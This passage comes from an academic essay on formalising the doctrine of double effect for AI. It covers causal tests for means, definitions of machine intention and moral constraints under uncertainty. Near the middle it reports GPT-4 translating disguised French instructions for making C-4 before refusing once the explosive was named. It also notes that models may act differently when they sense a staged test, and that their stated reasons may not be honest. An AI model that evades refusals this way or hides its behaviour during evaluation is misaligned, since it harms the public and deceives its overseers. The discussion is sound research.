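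This makes the doctrine computationally hard to apply. A plan in which a harmful effect occurs 30 times has more than a billion combinations to check. In this formalism, deciding whether the doctrine permits a plan is co-NP-complete. Roughly, it is quick to verify that a given combination rules out the plan, but no known method always finds such a combination quickly. Checking whether a plan maximises utility is PSPACE-complete, which is at least as hard and probably harder, since it involves searching through alternative plans as well as altering the given one. Checking only that no action is bad in itself is easy.

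The definition gives the usual verdicts on Switch and Footbridge, but the authors' model of Footbridge makes the usual verdict there easier to reach. The single action of pushing changes the man from "on the bridge" to "dead on the track", so he is dead before the trolley moves. The authors also value the push itself at −1, which is enough to forbid it without the condition on means. Berreby and colleagues, by contrast, think pushing is not wrong in itself.

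In the paper's model of Switch, the trolley's movement kills the man, and that movement is an automatic event outside the agent's plan. The definition deletes effects only from actions in the plan, so, taken literally, it can never treat a death that the trolley causes as a means. If a modeller adds the extra track for Loop and again lets the trolley do the killing, the bystander is permitted to turn the trolley. Thomson would welcome that verdict, but it does not depend on her argument. Extending the definition to automatic events would reverse the verdict.

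### Backup causes

But-for tests can miss a cause when a backup would have produced the same result, a well-known weakness that Berreby and colleagues illustrate with two children with rocks. Suzy's rock shatters a bottle while Billy stands by with a rock of his own. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy would have shattered the bottle, so her throw is not a but-for cause of the shattering. Their definition avoids this problem by following what her rock actually did.

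Suppose Footbridge had two men on the bridge, either heavy enough to stop the trolley alone. The bystander pushes both, and the trolley kills them. If either man had not died, the other would still have stopped the trolley, so neither death is a but-for cause of the rescue, and HERA counts neither as a means. Two deaths are still proportionate to five lives saved. HERA therefore forbids pushing one man but permits pushing two, as long as the modeller does not class pushing as bad in itself.

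Deleting everything about one man gives the same result if separate statements record the two pushes. The definition for plans does no better, although it was designed to handle the lamp and the candle. It can delete one fact from several actions, but the two deaths are different facts. Berreby and colleagues' program forbids the pushes if the modeller treats the men as one group that the crash kills in a single event. It cannot represent two simultaneous crashes because it allows only one automatic event at a time.

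*Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) develops a successor that allows simultaneous events. It uses the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, which counts something as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. In the paper's example, a village loses its drinking water after two factories discharge waste into a lake, and the waste from either would have been enough to cause the loss. Both factories are causes if they discharge the waste at the same time, but if one does so a few hours earlier, only that one is. In the double push, each man's body was enough to stop the trolley, so both deaths would count as means under this test.

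However, the NESS test would go wrong if there were a boulder on the track behind the workman in Loop. His body stops the trolley, so the test counts the collision as a cause of the rescue. But the boulder would have stopped it anyway, so the bystander doesn't need him to save the five. A but-for test correctly treats his death as a side effect. A test could handle both cases by deleting harms in every combination, including different harms together. It would count the harms to the two pushed men as means, because the five die without them, and the workman's death as a side effect, because the boulder would still stop the trolley.

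Even that test would be too lenient with a bystander who tips both a man and a boulder off the bridge when the boulder alone would save the five. It would count the man's death as a side effect because his death isn't needed. The act is wrong because she had a less harmful option. Many versions of the doctrine require the agent to look for one, but none of these formal versions does.

Another variation on Switch causes trouble for different definitions. Suppose a second person is standing behind the workman on the side track, and the trolley stops when it hits the workman. The workman's death protects the person behind him, who was in danger only because the bystander turned the trolley. His death does not help save the five, so the doctrine should still permit her to turn it. Berreby and colleagues' program forbids this because one bad event prevents another. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's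 F4 also forbids it, because it covers every good fact, not just those the agent was trying to bring about. HERA permits her to turn the trolley because it considers only consequences of the action, and the second person's survival is not one of them, since he would also have survived if she had done nothing.

The next table compares the verdicts of each definition. It uses the corrected wording of the person-deleting test and, for HERA, the single variable that covers both the man's collision and his death. It leaves out any judgement that pushing is bad in itself.

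| Definition | Switch | Footbridge | Loop | Two men pushed | Person behind the workman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict doctrine | permitted | forbidden | disputed | forbidden | permitted |
| Delete the person | permitted | forbidden | forbidden | permitted | forbidden |
| Trace the events | permitted | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| But-for cause (HERA) | permitted | forbidden | forbidden | permitted | permitted |
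| Delete effects from the plan | permitted | forbidden | permitted | permitted | permitted |

No definition matches the doctrine in both of the last two columns.

### Loop and the doctrine of triple effect

In Loop, the bystander saves the five only if the trolley hits the workman. Thomson treated the extra track in this case as morally unimportant. If she is right, using someone's death as a means can be permissible.

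A defender of the doctrine can reply that the extra track matters, because in Switch the five are safe as soon as the trolley turns, whereas in Loop they are safe only once it has hit someone. On this view, the programs that forbid turning the trolley in Loop are right, and the intuition that Loop resembles Switch is mistaken. But then anyone who permits turning the trolley in Switch must tell the bystander to check where the side track leads.

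Kamm wanted to keep both the permission to turn the trolley and most of the doctrine. In 2000 she proposed the *doctrine of triple effect*, which distinguishes doing something *in order to* bring about an effect from doing it *because* the effect will occur. Her example is a woman who wants to give a party so that she and her friends can have fun. The party will leave a mess, and she would not give it if she had to clean up alone. But she expects her friends to feel indebted to her and help. She gives the party partly because they will feel indebted, but she does not aim to make them feel indebted.

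Kamm applies this to Loop by distinguishing two threats. The trolley is already heading for the five from one direction, and the bystander turns it to remove that threat. Turning it creates a new threat, because the trolley could come round and hit the five from the other side. Turning it would be pointless if nothing stopped the trolley from reaching them that way, but hitting the workman will stop it. The bystander therefore acts because the workman will be hit, without intending that the workman be hit. In Footbridge there is only the original threat, and pushing the man removes it only by having the trolley hit him.

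Otsuka (2008), in *Double effect, triple effect and the trolley problem*, criticised this solution, and his subtitle compares reconciling the doctrine with looping cases to squaring the circle. One difficulty is that the party is an imperfect analogy. The hostess's main aim is for her guests to have fun, which they would even if nobody felt indebted. The bystander's main aim is to save the five, who survive only if the trolley hits the workman. Kamm can answer that the bystander's immediate aim is only to remove the first threat. But it is hard to see why anyone would want to remove a threat to people who will die a moment later from the same trolley.

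Govindarajulu and Bringsjord state that their system "subsumes" triple effect through F4, the condition on means, but F4 is the condition that forbids turning the trolley in Loop. Removing F4 and keeping F3b, which forbids only intended harm, would look more like Kamm's proposal. But in their simulation, pushing the man in Footbridge satisfied every condition except F4, so without F4 the program would permit the push, which Kamm's doctrine is meant to forbid.

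HERA has the same limitation. Without its condition on means, it would permit both Loop and Footbridge unless the modeller listed the death as intended in only one of them. Berreby and colleagues treat every means as intended, so they left triple effect for future work. Pereira and Saptawijaya encoded both double and triple effect in their early programs and obtained different verdicts from them. But where a programmer writes the label "intentional" into the rules for a case, the program applies Kamm's distinction without deriving it.

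A causal model could draw the distinction with a different rule. Let T₁ be the original threat to the five and T₂ the threat from the trolley coming round. The equations for Loop are then

D := A, T₁ := ¬A, T₂ := A ∧ ¬D, V := T₁ ∨ T₂.

Suppose the rule forbids a harm only if it is a but-for cause of removing T₁, the threat that existed before the agent acted. In Footbridge, D := A, T₁ := ¬D and V := T₁. Forcing D to be false makes T₁ true, so the rule forbids the push. In Loop, forcing D to be false leaves T₁ false because the trolley has turned, so the rule permits turning it. The rule also permits turning the trolley when someone is standing behind the workman, since that person too was in no danger beforehand.

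None of the programs has such a rule, and adding it would not settle the argument with Kamm's critics. Substituting the two threats into the equation for V gives ¬A ∨ (A ∧ ¬D), which is equivalent to ¬A ∨ ¬D, the equation for Loop in the earlier table. The two models therefore predict the same survivors in every possible situation. They differ in whether one trolley approaching the same five people by two routes counts as one threat or two, and the modeller must decide this before running the program.

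## Defining what a machine intends

A test for means is based on how events cause one another. What someone intends also depends on what she believes and wants, so even a flawless test can give the wrong answer about intention. Suppose the bystander in Loop cannot see that the side track rejoins the main one. She throws the switch thinking that the trolley will kill the workman and roll on. His death does save the five, but it was not part of her plan. If she wrongly believed that an ordinary side track looped back, she would be planning for the trolley to hit him, although the collision would help nobody. The test also fails for Kamm's driver, who intends his enemy's death although it is not a means to anything.

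To apply the condition on intention, a program needs a record of what the agent believes about the situation and what its goals are.

### Outcomes that a choice depends on

Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, start from an influence diagram, a causal model with extra nodes for the agent's decisions and for what she values. Their program finds the best choice, deletes some outcomes from the diagram and finds the best choice again. The agent intends an outcome if it belongs to a smallest set whose deletion changes the choice. In Switch, deleting the workman's death changes nothing, because the bystander would still throw the switch to save the five. Throwing the switch has a small negative value, so she would leave it alone if the rescue of the five were deleted, and the model therefore counts their rescue,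 but not the workman's death, as intended.

The method also covers plans. In a layout the researchers invented, one person is on the main track, five are on the side track, and a second switch leads from the side track to an empty branch. Throwing the first switch sends the trolley towards the five, which makes sense only if the agent also means to throw the second. The program counts that later step as part of what she intends.

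To test the model, the researchers showed 100 online participants eleven versions of Switch in which a man called Hank throws the switch. Each track held one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother. Participants said whether Hank acted permissibly, whether he threw the switch to kill those on the side track, and whether he threw it to save the others. The model inferred Hank's wishes from his choice, allowing for a small chance that he wanted people dead. Its predictions correlated with the average answers at 0.97, or 0.95 with only three adjustable parameters.

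That fit is limited evidence about the doctrine because all eleven versions used the plain side track, where nobody's death was a means of saving anyone. The experiment tested how people guess at Hank's wishes. For Loop, the researchers relied on an earlier finding, consistent with their model, that people judge turning the trolley less permissible there than in Switch.

Moral disapproval may also have influenced the answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Joshua Knobe's finding that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. Someone who steers a trolley onto a workman to spare a rare wildflower seems to intend his death, even though the tracks are laid out as in Switch. People judging Hank were likewise most inclined to see an intention to kill when he saved no more people than he killed, or when he killed his brother. The model treats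 this as a reasonable inference about what Hank wanted. If their answers partly reflected disapproval, a machine fitted to them would base its moral verdicts on other moral verdicts.

The model predicts permissibility by giving 80% of the weight to the chance that Hank intended no harm and 20% to the net number of lives saved, with both compressed to a scale from 0 to 1. With the published parameters and a net saving of four lives, it predicts that about 87% of people will approve if they are sure he intended no harm, and about 16% if they are sure he did. Because of the compression, approval in the second case can't exceed 21% however many lives are saved, so the formula comes close to the strict doctrine even though it looks like a trade-off.

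Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, replace deletion with a different operation. They hold an outcome at the value that the action would give it, and ask whether the agent would still have a reason to act. An agent who does *a* intends to affect an outcome if it belongs to a set S such that, for some alternative *a*′,

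EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a*′, with S held as *a* would leave it),

and no smaller part of S meets the condition. EU is expected utility, calculated from the agent's own beliefs and values.

The definition uses sets because people can have several reasons for one act. Suppose Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch, and he wants both of them dead. If either death were certain anyway, he would still plant the bomb to kill the other person, so only guaranteeing both deaths would remove his reason. If he cares only about Rufus, guaranteeing Rufus's death would be enough, so the smallest set leaves out Sibella's death, which is a side effect. Under a further clause, if a patient dies in a risky operation, the surgeon still intended to affect whether the patient lived, and the outcome he intended was the best one he thought possible.

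To apply the definition to the trolley cases, let each death count −1 and acting count −0.1. As before, A stands for the bystander acting, D for the one person dying, V for the five dying and H for the trolley hitting the man. Acting is worth −1.1 in every row below, so the bystander intends an outcome if guaranteeing it would make doing nothing worth at least −1.1.

| Case | Equations | Outcome guaranteed | Value of doing nothing | Does she intend it? |
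|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | D := A, V := ¬A | the five live | 0 | yes |
| Switch | D := A, V := ¬A | the one dies | −6 | no |
| Footbridge, one variable | D := A, V := ¬D | the one dies | −1 | yes |
| Footbridge, two variables | H := A, D := H, V := ¬H | the trolley hits him | −1 | yes |
| Footbridge, two variables | H := A, D := H, V := ¬H | the one dies | −6 | no |

In Switch, if the workman were certain to die anyway, the bystander would have no reason to stand back, because six people would die if he did. In the one-variable version of Footbridge, the death of the man who is pushed stops the trolley, so if that death were guaranteed, there would be no point in pushing him.

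The definition also applies to Kamm's driver. The equations are those of Switch, but suppose he values his enemy's death at +10 and is indifferent to the five. Turning the trolley is worth 9.9 to him. If the enemy's death were guaranteed, doing nothing would be worth 10, so he intends the death. A driver who is pleased by the death but would not have turned the trolley for its sake does not intend it.

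### The closeness problem

In the last two rows of the table, the pusher has an excuse. He can say he wanted only for the man's body to stop the trolley, and would have been glad if the man had walked away unharmed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner get the same pair of results for Loop, and note that a single variable suits an agent who cannot imagine the collision without the death.

The problem of closeness is that an agent can claim to have intended something narrower than the harm he caused. Someone who dynamites a man out of a cave mouth can say he meant only to clear the opening, not to kill him. Jonathan Bennett suggested that a terror bomber could similarly say he needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war is over. If such excuses work, the doctrine's condition on intention forbids very little.

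An older definition of intention still lets the pusher say he did not intend the man's death. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) uses Cohen and Levesque's 1990 definition, "choice with commitment". On their account, agents keep track of whether they are achieving what they intend, and need not intend every side effect they expect. The pusher is committed to the collision, since he would have to find another way to get the man in front of the trolley if the man landed beside the track. But if the man stopped the trolley and lived, the pusher would have nothing left to do, so he is not committed to the death.

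The simplest repair is to count being hit by a trolley as a harm in itself. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues do this in effect when they treat the intended collision in Loop as an intention to harm. But the event the plan depends on may be harmless. Suppose the bystander pushes a man onto a pressure plate on a side track, and his weight diverts the trolley away from the five and onto that track. The plan requires only that he be on the plate, and it would work just as well if the trolley then missed him. The repair therefore permits the push, because standing on the plate is not itself a harm.

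Quinn's idea of direct agency deals with the plate, because the bystander deliberately involves the man and that involvement kills him. To apply the idea, a program needs a test for intention, a causal link from what the agent intends to the harm, and a label on each variable naming the people it involves. In Footbridge, the bystander intends the collision, which involves the man and kills him, so the program forbids the push even if the man's death has its own variable.

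The program's verdicts depend heavily on the labels. Suppose the modeller gives Switch a variable T for the trolley turning, so that T := A, D := T and V := ¬T. These are the two-variable equations for Footbridge with one letter changed. The bystander intends the turning, which kills the workman. The program permits Switch and forbids Footbridge only because somebody has recorded that a collision with a man involves him and that a change of track does not. That labelling seems right, but no calculation on the equations could have produced it.

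Critics object that Quinn's category is too broad. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade uses his own body to shield his friends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kagan argues that if someone else had shoved him onto it, everyone would say that the shover intended the harm as a means, so the same should hold when the soldier jumps. A surgeon who attempts a dangerous operation and a parent who throws a child from a burning building also deliberately involve the person they put at risk. If these acts are permissible, something other than the distinction between direct and indirect agency has to explain why.

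Consent might explain some of these cases. *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, by Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues, mentions that the doctrine might rest on a special right not to be used without one's consent. That would account for the soldier and most patients. A baby at a window cannot consent, so the program would also need a rule for involving people for their own good.

Other repairs treat an effect as intended if it is inseparably close to something the agent intends. A program would need a relation specifying which pairs of events are close, and a workable one is hard to find. If closeness means that one event logically entails the other, the pusher can still claim he did not intend the man's death, since it is logically possible for the man to stop the trolley and survive. If it means near certainty, the tactical bomber intends the civilian deaths, because he is as sure of them as the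 terror bomber is. The modeller could mark the pairs by hand, but this amounts to choosing between the one-variable and two-variable models of Footbridge.

The same problem arises in a traditional application of the doctrine, which permits removing a pregnant woman's cancerous womb but forbids an abortion to save her life. The foetus's death is a side effect in both operations if the doctrine is read strictly, and a means in both if it is read generously. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no clear resolution has emerged.

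### Two cars and a dog

The worked example derived intentions from a utility function. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that this is not always possible. They imagine two driving systems that must each hit either a human or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and does so whenever it can. They hold that two systems can share a situation, a utility function and a set of options while only one complies with the doctrine.

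A car that prefers to kill dogs has a different utility function from an ordinary car only if the function records each car's own preferences. In their formalism, it records how good or bad each fact is, and a dead dog is equally bad whoever killed it. If it records preferences instead, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition can distinguish the cars. Suppose a human death counts −10 for both cars, and the dog's death counts −1 for the ordinary car and +1 for the other. If the human's survival were guaranteed, the ordinary car would have no reason to hit the dog. The other car would lose its reason only if the dog were also certain to die, so it intends the dog's death.

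Their other argument is that intention depends on how likely an agent thinks an outcome is, as well as on its utility. Winning a million dollars has high utility, but most people don't expect to win it and so don't intend to. A definition of intention must therefore at least include beliefs, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's does.

What an agent intends depends on which alternatives are considered, as well as on its values and beliefs. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is not working, but only to impress her if the alternative is another job at the same pay. Two observers who agree about his values and beliefs could therefore disagree about his intentions because they considered different alternatives.

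Govindarajulu and Bringsjord set a "gray box" requirement, under which an outside checker must be able to establish at any moment what the system intends and what it must not do. The checker needs more than a record of the system's inputs and outputs, but not full access to its workings. A classical planning program largely meets the requirement because engineers give it an explicit goal. If a system only maximises reward, its engineers have to break its states into separate features so that a checker can tell good effects from bad ones, and they may also have to specify goal states.

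An agent's explicit goal can leave out a harm that its plan depends on. In the trolley simulation, the program derives its intention from its duty. It ought to save the two people on the main track and believes that it ought to, so it intends to save them. Nothing in this derivation produces an intention to harm the third person, even when the agent pushes him in front of the trolley, so the push failed only the condition on means. Someone who checked only this system's intentions would find the goal of saving two people, but not that the plan needs the third person's body.

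### Inferring intentions from behaviour

Developers do not write an explicit goal into a large neural network. They can ask it why it acted, but, as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord note, they then rely on it to report its internal states honestly. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a definition that observers can apply without asking the agent. An agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had that action also been guaranteed to produce the outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car, which is inside. He would have left the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still have burned it down if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

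Ward and colleagues' definition is close to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's 2018 definition, but it corrects a fault. Suppose a video app benefits when its user watches, and benefits most if he falls asleep with the app running, which the app cannot cause. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's rule selects the best outcome the agent thinks possible, so it implies that the app intends the viewing during sleep and not the viewing it causes with addictive videos. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent can intentionally cause only what it believes its decision affects.

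The behavioural version tests intention by having an observer guarantee the outcome in the agent's surroundings and watch whether the agent changes course. The researchers prove that this agrees with the version based on beliefs and values if the agent always chooses optimally and never changes course without gaining by it. They apply it to published experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin normally lies at the far end of the level. One trained agent kept running to the end even when experimenters put the coin right in front of it, so it was not running there to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course.

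Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4. A user who feared he was having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and the model told him to call for emergency help. When he added that an ambulance was already on its way, the model recommended the aspirin instead. Under the test, this change means that the model's first answer was intended to get him medical attention.

Another result is harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. But it may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or it may have recognised them all along and given more weight to avoiding harm once he named it. The added sentence both guaranteed an outcome and changed the model's information, so the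 change in behaviour cannot show which explanation is right.

The researchers also told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", explained that the user would first have to say "monkey", and asked for its reasoning. Its stated reasoning matched its behaviour. But the researchers had supplied the goal and asked for the reasoning, so the match is weak evidence that a model would disclose a goal nobody had given it. These are a few demonstrations on an old model, and they do not measure how often stated reasons are wrong. Testing behaviour avoids relying on stated reasons, but a system may behave differently if it recognises that a situation is staged.

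An observer could apply the test to Footbridge by telling a model that a barrier will stop the trolley and checking whether it still recommends the push. If it no longer does, it was recommending the push in order to stop the trolley. To find out whether it intended the collision or the death, the observer would need to describe a case in which one happens without the other, which would also change many other details.

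Some learned systems may have no internal states that the distinction between means and side effects could describe. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers agents that learn by trial and error which actions earn reward, without building a model of the world. It applies the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition, under which a person intends a result if he wants it, believes that his act might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. Reward could stand in for wanting and learned preferences for belief, though the paper concedes that this may stretch the notion of belief too far. Suppose such an agent loses a point for each death. In Switch it learns a value of −1 for acting and −5 for doing nothing, and it learns the same values in Footbridge. The agent might have intentions in Duff's sense, but these values do not show whether the man's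 death is a means or a side effect.

### Whether machines have intentions

Many people would say that a machine's "intentions" are only a metaphor, and that only the people who design or use it intend anything. Computer scientists have no agreed definition of intention with which to answer this objection. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that a standard textbook on multi-agent systems called the search for a formal definition "the road to hell", but the thesis does define intention for agents that maximise reward over a series of steps.

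Lawyers can instead look for the intention in people. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) finds it unclear whether courts would ever recognize any form of intent in an AI system. It describes how a court could attribute intent to the system through its designer, who may have aimed at a result, foreseen it as a by-product, or merely been able to foresee it. It reads the EU's AI Act as using the last standard, under which developers count as intending any foreseeable harm. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) takes a narrower view, applying Ward and colleagues' definition to the design and counting an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason for the system's architecture.

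The broader legal standards cannot serve the doctrine of double effect, because they erase its distinction between intended and merely foreseen harm. Anyone who designs a machine to turn trolleys can foresee the workman's death. The legal scholar Hal Ashton's requirements for a definition of algorithmic intent, which Ward and colleagues summarise, allow for indirectly intended side effects, so a man who blows up a plane for the insurance money counts as murdering the passengers. The law has good reason to convict him. The doctrine also condemns him, but on the ground that an insurance payment does not justify killing the passengers.

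What a machine does can also differ from what its designers intended. The developers of the CoinRun agent rewarded it for getting the coin, but it learned to run to the end of the level, so someone who looked only at their purposes would have predicted its behaviour wrongly. The definitions based on choice make no claim about consciousness and require only that the machine's choice depend on an outcome in a particular way. Engineers can care about that dependence whether or not it counts as intention.

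*Autonomised harming* (Eggert, 2023) gives the example of an autonomous weapon that kills civilians and destroys a nearby arms factory. If the weapon was aiming at the factory, the deaths may have been a proportionate side effect. If it malfunctioned, or someone hacked it to attack civilians, the destruction of the factory was the side effect and the killing was wrong. Nobody can tell which of these happened without knowing why the weapon acted.

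She also worries that people could make a forbidden act permissible by delegating it to a robot. Part of what is wrong with pushing the man off the footbridge may be the agent's readiness to use him. If a robot cannot have that attitude, its push lacks the feature that made the act wrong. An obvious answer is that the attitude belongs to whoever gives the robot the job. An engineer who writes a rule for pushing people off bridges has decided to use whoever is standing there.

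Eggert suggests focusing on the rights of potential victims, for instance by programming weapons never to kill civilians. That closes the loophole, but it also forbids the tactical raid, which the doctrine exists to permit. A right not to be *used* would preserve the distinction, but applying it still requires identifying a plan, either the machine's or its designer's, in which the victim has a part.

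### Whether intention affects permissibility

Thomson thought asking about intentions was the wrong way to decide what someone may do. She imagined a pilot who has orders to bomb a town with a munitions factory and a children's hospital, and who asks whether he may do it. She thought it would be very odd to tell him that it depends on what he would be aiming at, as if he should examine his own mind instead of the town. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, T. M. Scanlon similarly holds that a bad intention can reveal a fault in how someone reasoned but does not make an otherwise permissible act impermissible.

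The car that likes killing dogs is a good case for Thomson and Scanlon. It has to hit either the human or the dog. Hitting the dog fails the condition on intention, and hitting the human fails the condition on proportionality, so a calculus that applies both conditions permits neither action. Thomson and Scanlon can say that the car should hit the dog and that its owners should then take it off the road.

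A defender of the doctrine can answer that the doctrine applies to acting on a plan, and that the same movement can be part of several plans. The pilot may not bomb the town in order to kill children, but he may be permitted to bomb it in order to destroy the factory. Likewise, the car may hit the dog in order to spare the human. This advice is of limited use to people, who cannot easily choose their motives, but it is more useful to engineers, who can retrain the car.

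Another defence is that intentions shape what an agent does next. In Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' two-switch layout, sending the trolley towards the five is acceptable only if the agent means to throw the second switch. A terror bomber who learns that the civilians have left town has a reason to follow them. Scanlon's side can accept this, because here the intention matters as evidence of what will happen. If an engineer knew every later step the machine would take, knowing its intention would add nothing to the prediction.

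Thomson and Scanlon can still object to the push in Footbridge on the basis of the man's rights, as Thomson did in 1985. A modeller who agrees with them could also drop the condition on intention and keep the one on means. The calculus would still need to represent what the agent believes. If it applied the means condition to the actual track layout, it would classify as impermissible the choice of the bystander who could not see that the side track looped back, even though, as far as she knew, her choice was the same as the one in Switch.

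## Verdicts when outcomes are uncertain

A bystander who cannot see where the side track goes might think there is a 20% chance that it loops back to the five. The workman's death would be a means of saving them if the track loops back, and a side effect if it doesn't. The doctrine's four conditions don't cover a 20% chance of using someone as a means. Trolley cases avoid the question because the outcome of each option is stipulated. A machine has only estimates, and almost everything it does carries some chance of breaking any rule about harm.

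### Constraints and small chances

Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, use this problem to argue against theories that forbid some kinds of act however much good they would do. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, describes the three answers such a theory can give when an act might be one it forbids.

If a moral theory rules out every act that has any chance of being of a forbidden kind, it rules out nearly everything. Driving a friend to the airport might kill a pedestrian, and nearly any act might break a forgotten promise. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, calls this the paralysis problem. If the theory instead rules out only acts that are certain to be of a forbidden kind, the prohibition almost never applies, because almost nothing is certain. The remaining option is a probability cutoff somewhere in between.

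Smith and Jackson's objection to a cutoff involves two skiers, each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier above it. Under his moral theory, he should kill deliberate attackers but never kill someone who endangers others innocently, and he can't tell which these skiers are. Suppose the cutoff is a 10% chance of killing an innocent person, and each skier, independently, has a 6% chance of being innocent. The marksman may then shoot either skier considered alone, but he may not shoot both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.94² = 11.64%.

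He could reply that one should judge each shot separately. But if he can kill both skiers with a single bullet, firing it is one act with an 11.64% chance of killing an innocent person. The theory therefore forbids that shot, although it would allow him to use two bullets.

Much smaller risks also add up. If 106 acts each have a 0.1% chance of killing an innocent person, their combined risk exceeds the same 10% cutoff. A robot that made one such decision a day would exceed it in under four months. Huemer gives the example of a court system that convicts only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of the cutoff. Over millions of trials, it will still almost certainly punish innocent people.

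### Attempts to rescue the constraint

The strict doctrine of double effect absolutely forbids only intended harm, and perhaps an agent can be sure what she intends even though nobody can be sure what an act will cause. Huemer gives two objections. People may have unconscious intentions, and the doctrine normally protects the innocent, so an agent who is certain she intends to harm someone may still be unsure whether he is innocent. The first objection is weaker for a planning program with an explicit goal that engineers can inspect, but the second applies to machines as much as to people.

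Another reply extends the cutoff to sequences of acts, so that the first shot uses up most of the risk the marksman may take. Huemer answers that a juror who has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence would need stronger proof in her next trial than a juror who has not.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch proposed in 2008 that the cutoff should apply to each potential victim separately. The marksman may then shoot both skiers, since neither faces more than a 6% chance of being killed while innocent. Huemer's counterexample is a soldier who can end a war in any of three ways, each saving many more lives than it takes. Shooting one man carries a 10.1% chance of killing an innocent person. Bombing a building carries a 10% chance of killing 500. Or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million. A limit of 10% per person permits the soldier to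 destroy the city but not to shoot the man.

Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* addresses a different complaint, that any cutoff is arbitrary. Suppose you have tickets for a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. On an absolutist view, keeping a promise is better than any ordinary pleasure, and breaking one is worse than any ordinary loss. If you made no promise, the game is the better choice. Once the chance that you promised reaches 50%, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some, so it is the better choice even if you don't multiply probabilities by values. Below 50%, this argument doesn't settle which option is better.

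That is a principled cutoff, but a high one. It would let a judge risk a 49% chance of punishing an innocent person, unless some further principle demanded more caution, which Tarsney allows. In simple cases it also depends on the assumption that keeping a promise is better than going to the game when no promise was made. If keeping it made painting no better, painting would win only when you were certain you had promised. To apply the argument to a push that may or may not be forbidden, one would have to say that refraining from a forbidden push, and letting five people die, is better than saving them by a permitted one. That is much harder to accept. (Tarsney argues that enough uncertainty about other things removes the need for this assumption and can lower the cutoff.)

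Tarsney responds to the skiers case by arguing that the marksman makes two choices, even if he kills both skiers with one bullet, because he can decide each skier's fate separately. But if he can only shoot both or neither, he makes a single choice, and its risk exceeds the 10% cutoff. He may therefore kill both with one bullet only if he could also have shot them separately. Tarsney concedes that this conclusion is extremely counterintuitive.

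Lee-Stronach proves that no theory that judges an act by its own risks alone can give a verdict on every act, permit some risks, forbid others that fall short of certainty, and also treat morally equivalent acts alike. A theory that compares an act with its alternatives can do better, for example by forbidding any act that carries more risk of a violation than necessary. The danger is that such a theory would require minimising the chance of a violation whatever the consequences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes about lexical priority. Some absolutists would therefore ignore very small chances. Barrington (2022) examines that proposal in *Deontological decision theory*, including the problem that whether a chance is small enough to ignore can depend on how finely one divides up the possibilities.

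Huemer's own solution is to give up infinite weights. If violations have finite weight, a 6% chance of a violation has 6% of that weight. The expected penalties for the two shots then add up, as do the lives saved, so the two shots are permissible together whenever each is permissible alone.

An absolutist can imitate this by capping the value of doing good. In the encyclopedia's example, saving lives is worth at most 100 in total, and killing an innocent person counts as a loss of 1,000. No number of lives then justifies a certain killing, but enough lives can justify a risk of up to 10%. Strangely, though, the cap leads to different verdicts on the two skiers, who are alike in every relevant way. Suppose saving ten lives is worth 70. The first shot has an expected loss of 60, so it is worth taking. The second has the same expected loss but can add at most 30 because of the cap, so the marksman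 should shoot one skier and let the other kill ten people.

### Risk in the conscience calculator

Sweeney's conscience calculator averages over uncertainty about blame, so it handles the skiers consistently. If nobody could easily have put a skier in danger, the right-to-life equation gives shooting him a weight of about 90,900 if he is innocent and 0.001 if he planned the avalanche. Letting ten people die has a weight of 10. A machine may therefore shoot only if the chance that he is innocent is below about one in 9,100. A second skier doubles both sides of the comparison, so the number of bullets doesn't change the verdict.

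The calculator does have a cutoff, but it concerns the danger that a wrongdoer poses. Sweeney's example is a villain who plays Russian roulette on someone with a 100-barrel gun, exposing the victim to a 1% risk of death. He thinks that killing the villain as a last resort is justified for any risk above about 0.1%. Above the cutoff, the villain's right to life has the same tiny weight as if he were certain to kill. Below it, the calculator multiplies his ordinary weight by

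arctan(*x*) / (π/2), where *x* = 0.001 × (0.1% / risk − 1),

but never lets the result fall below the weight he has above the cutoff. The 0.001 in *x* is adjustable and sets how quickly his rights recover. With an ordinary weight of 90,872 and a villain who planned the attack, the results are as follows.

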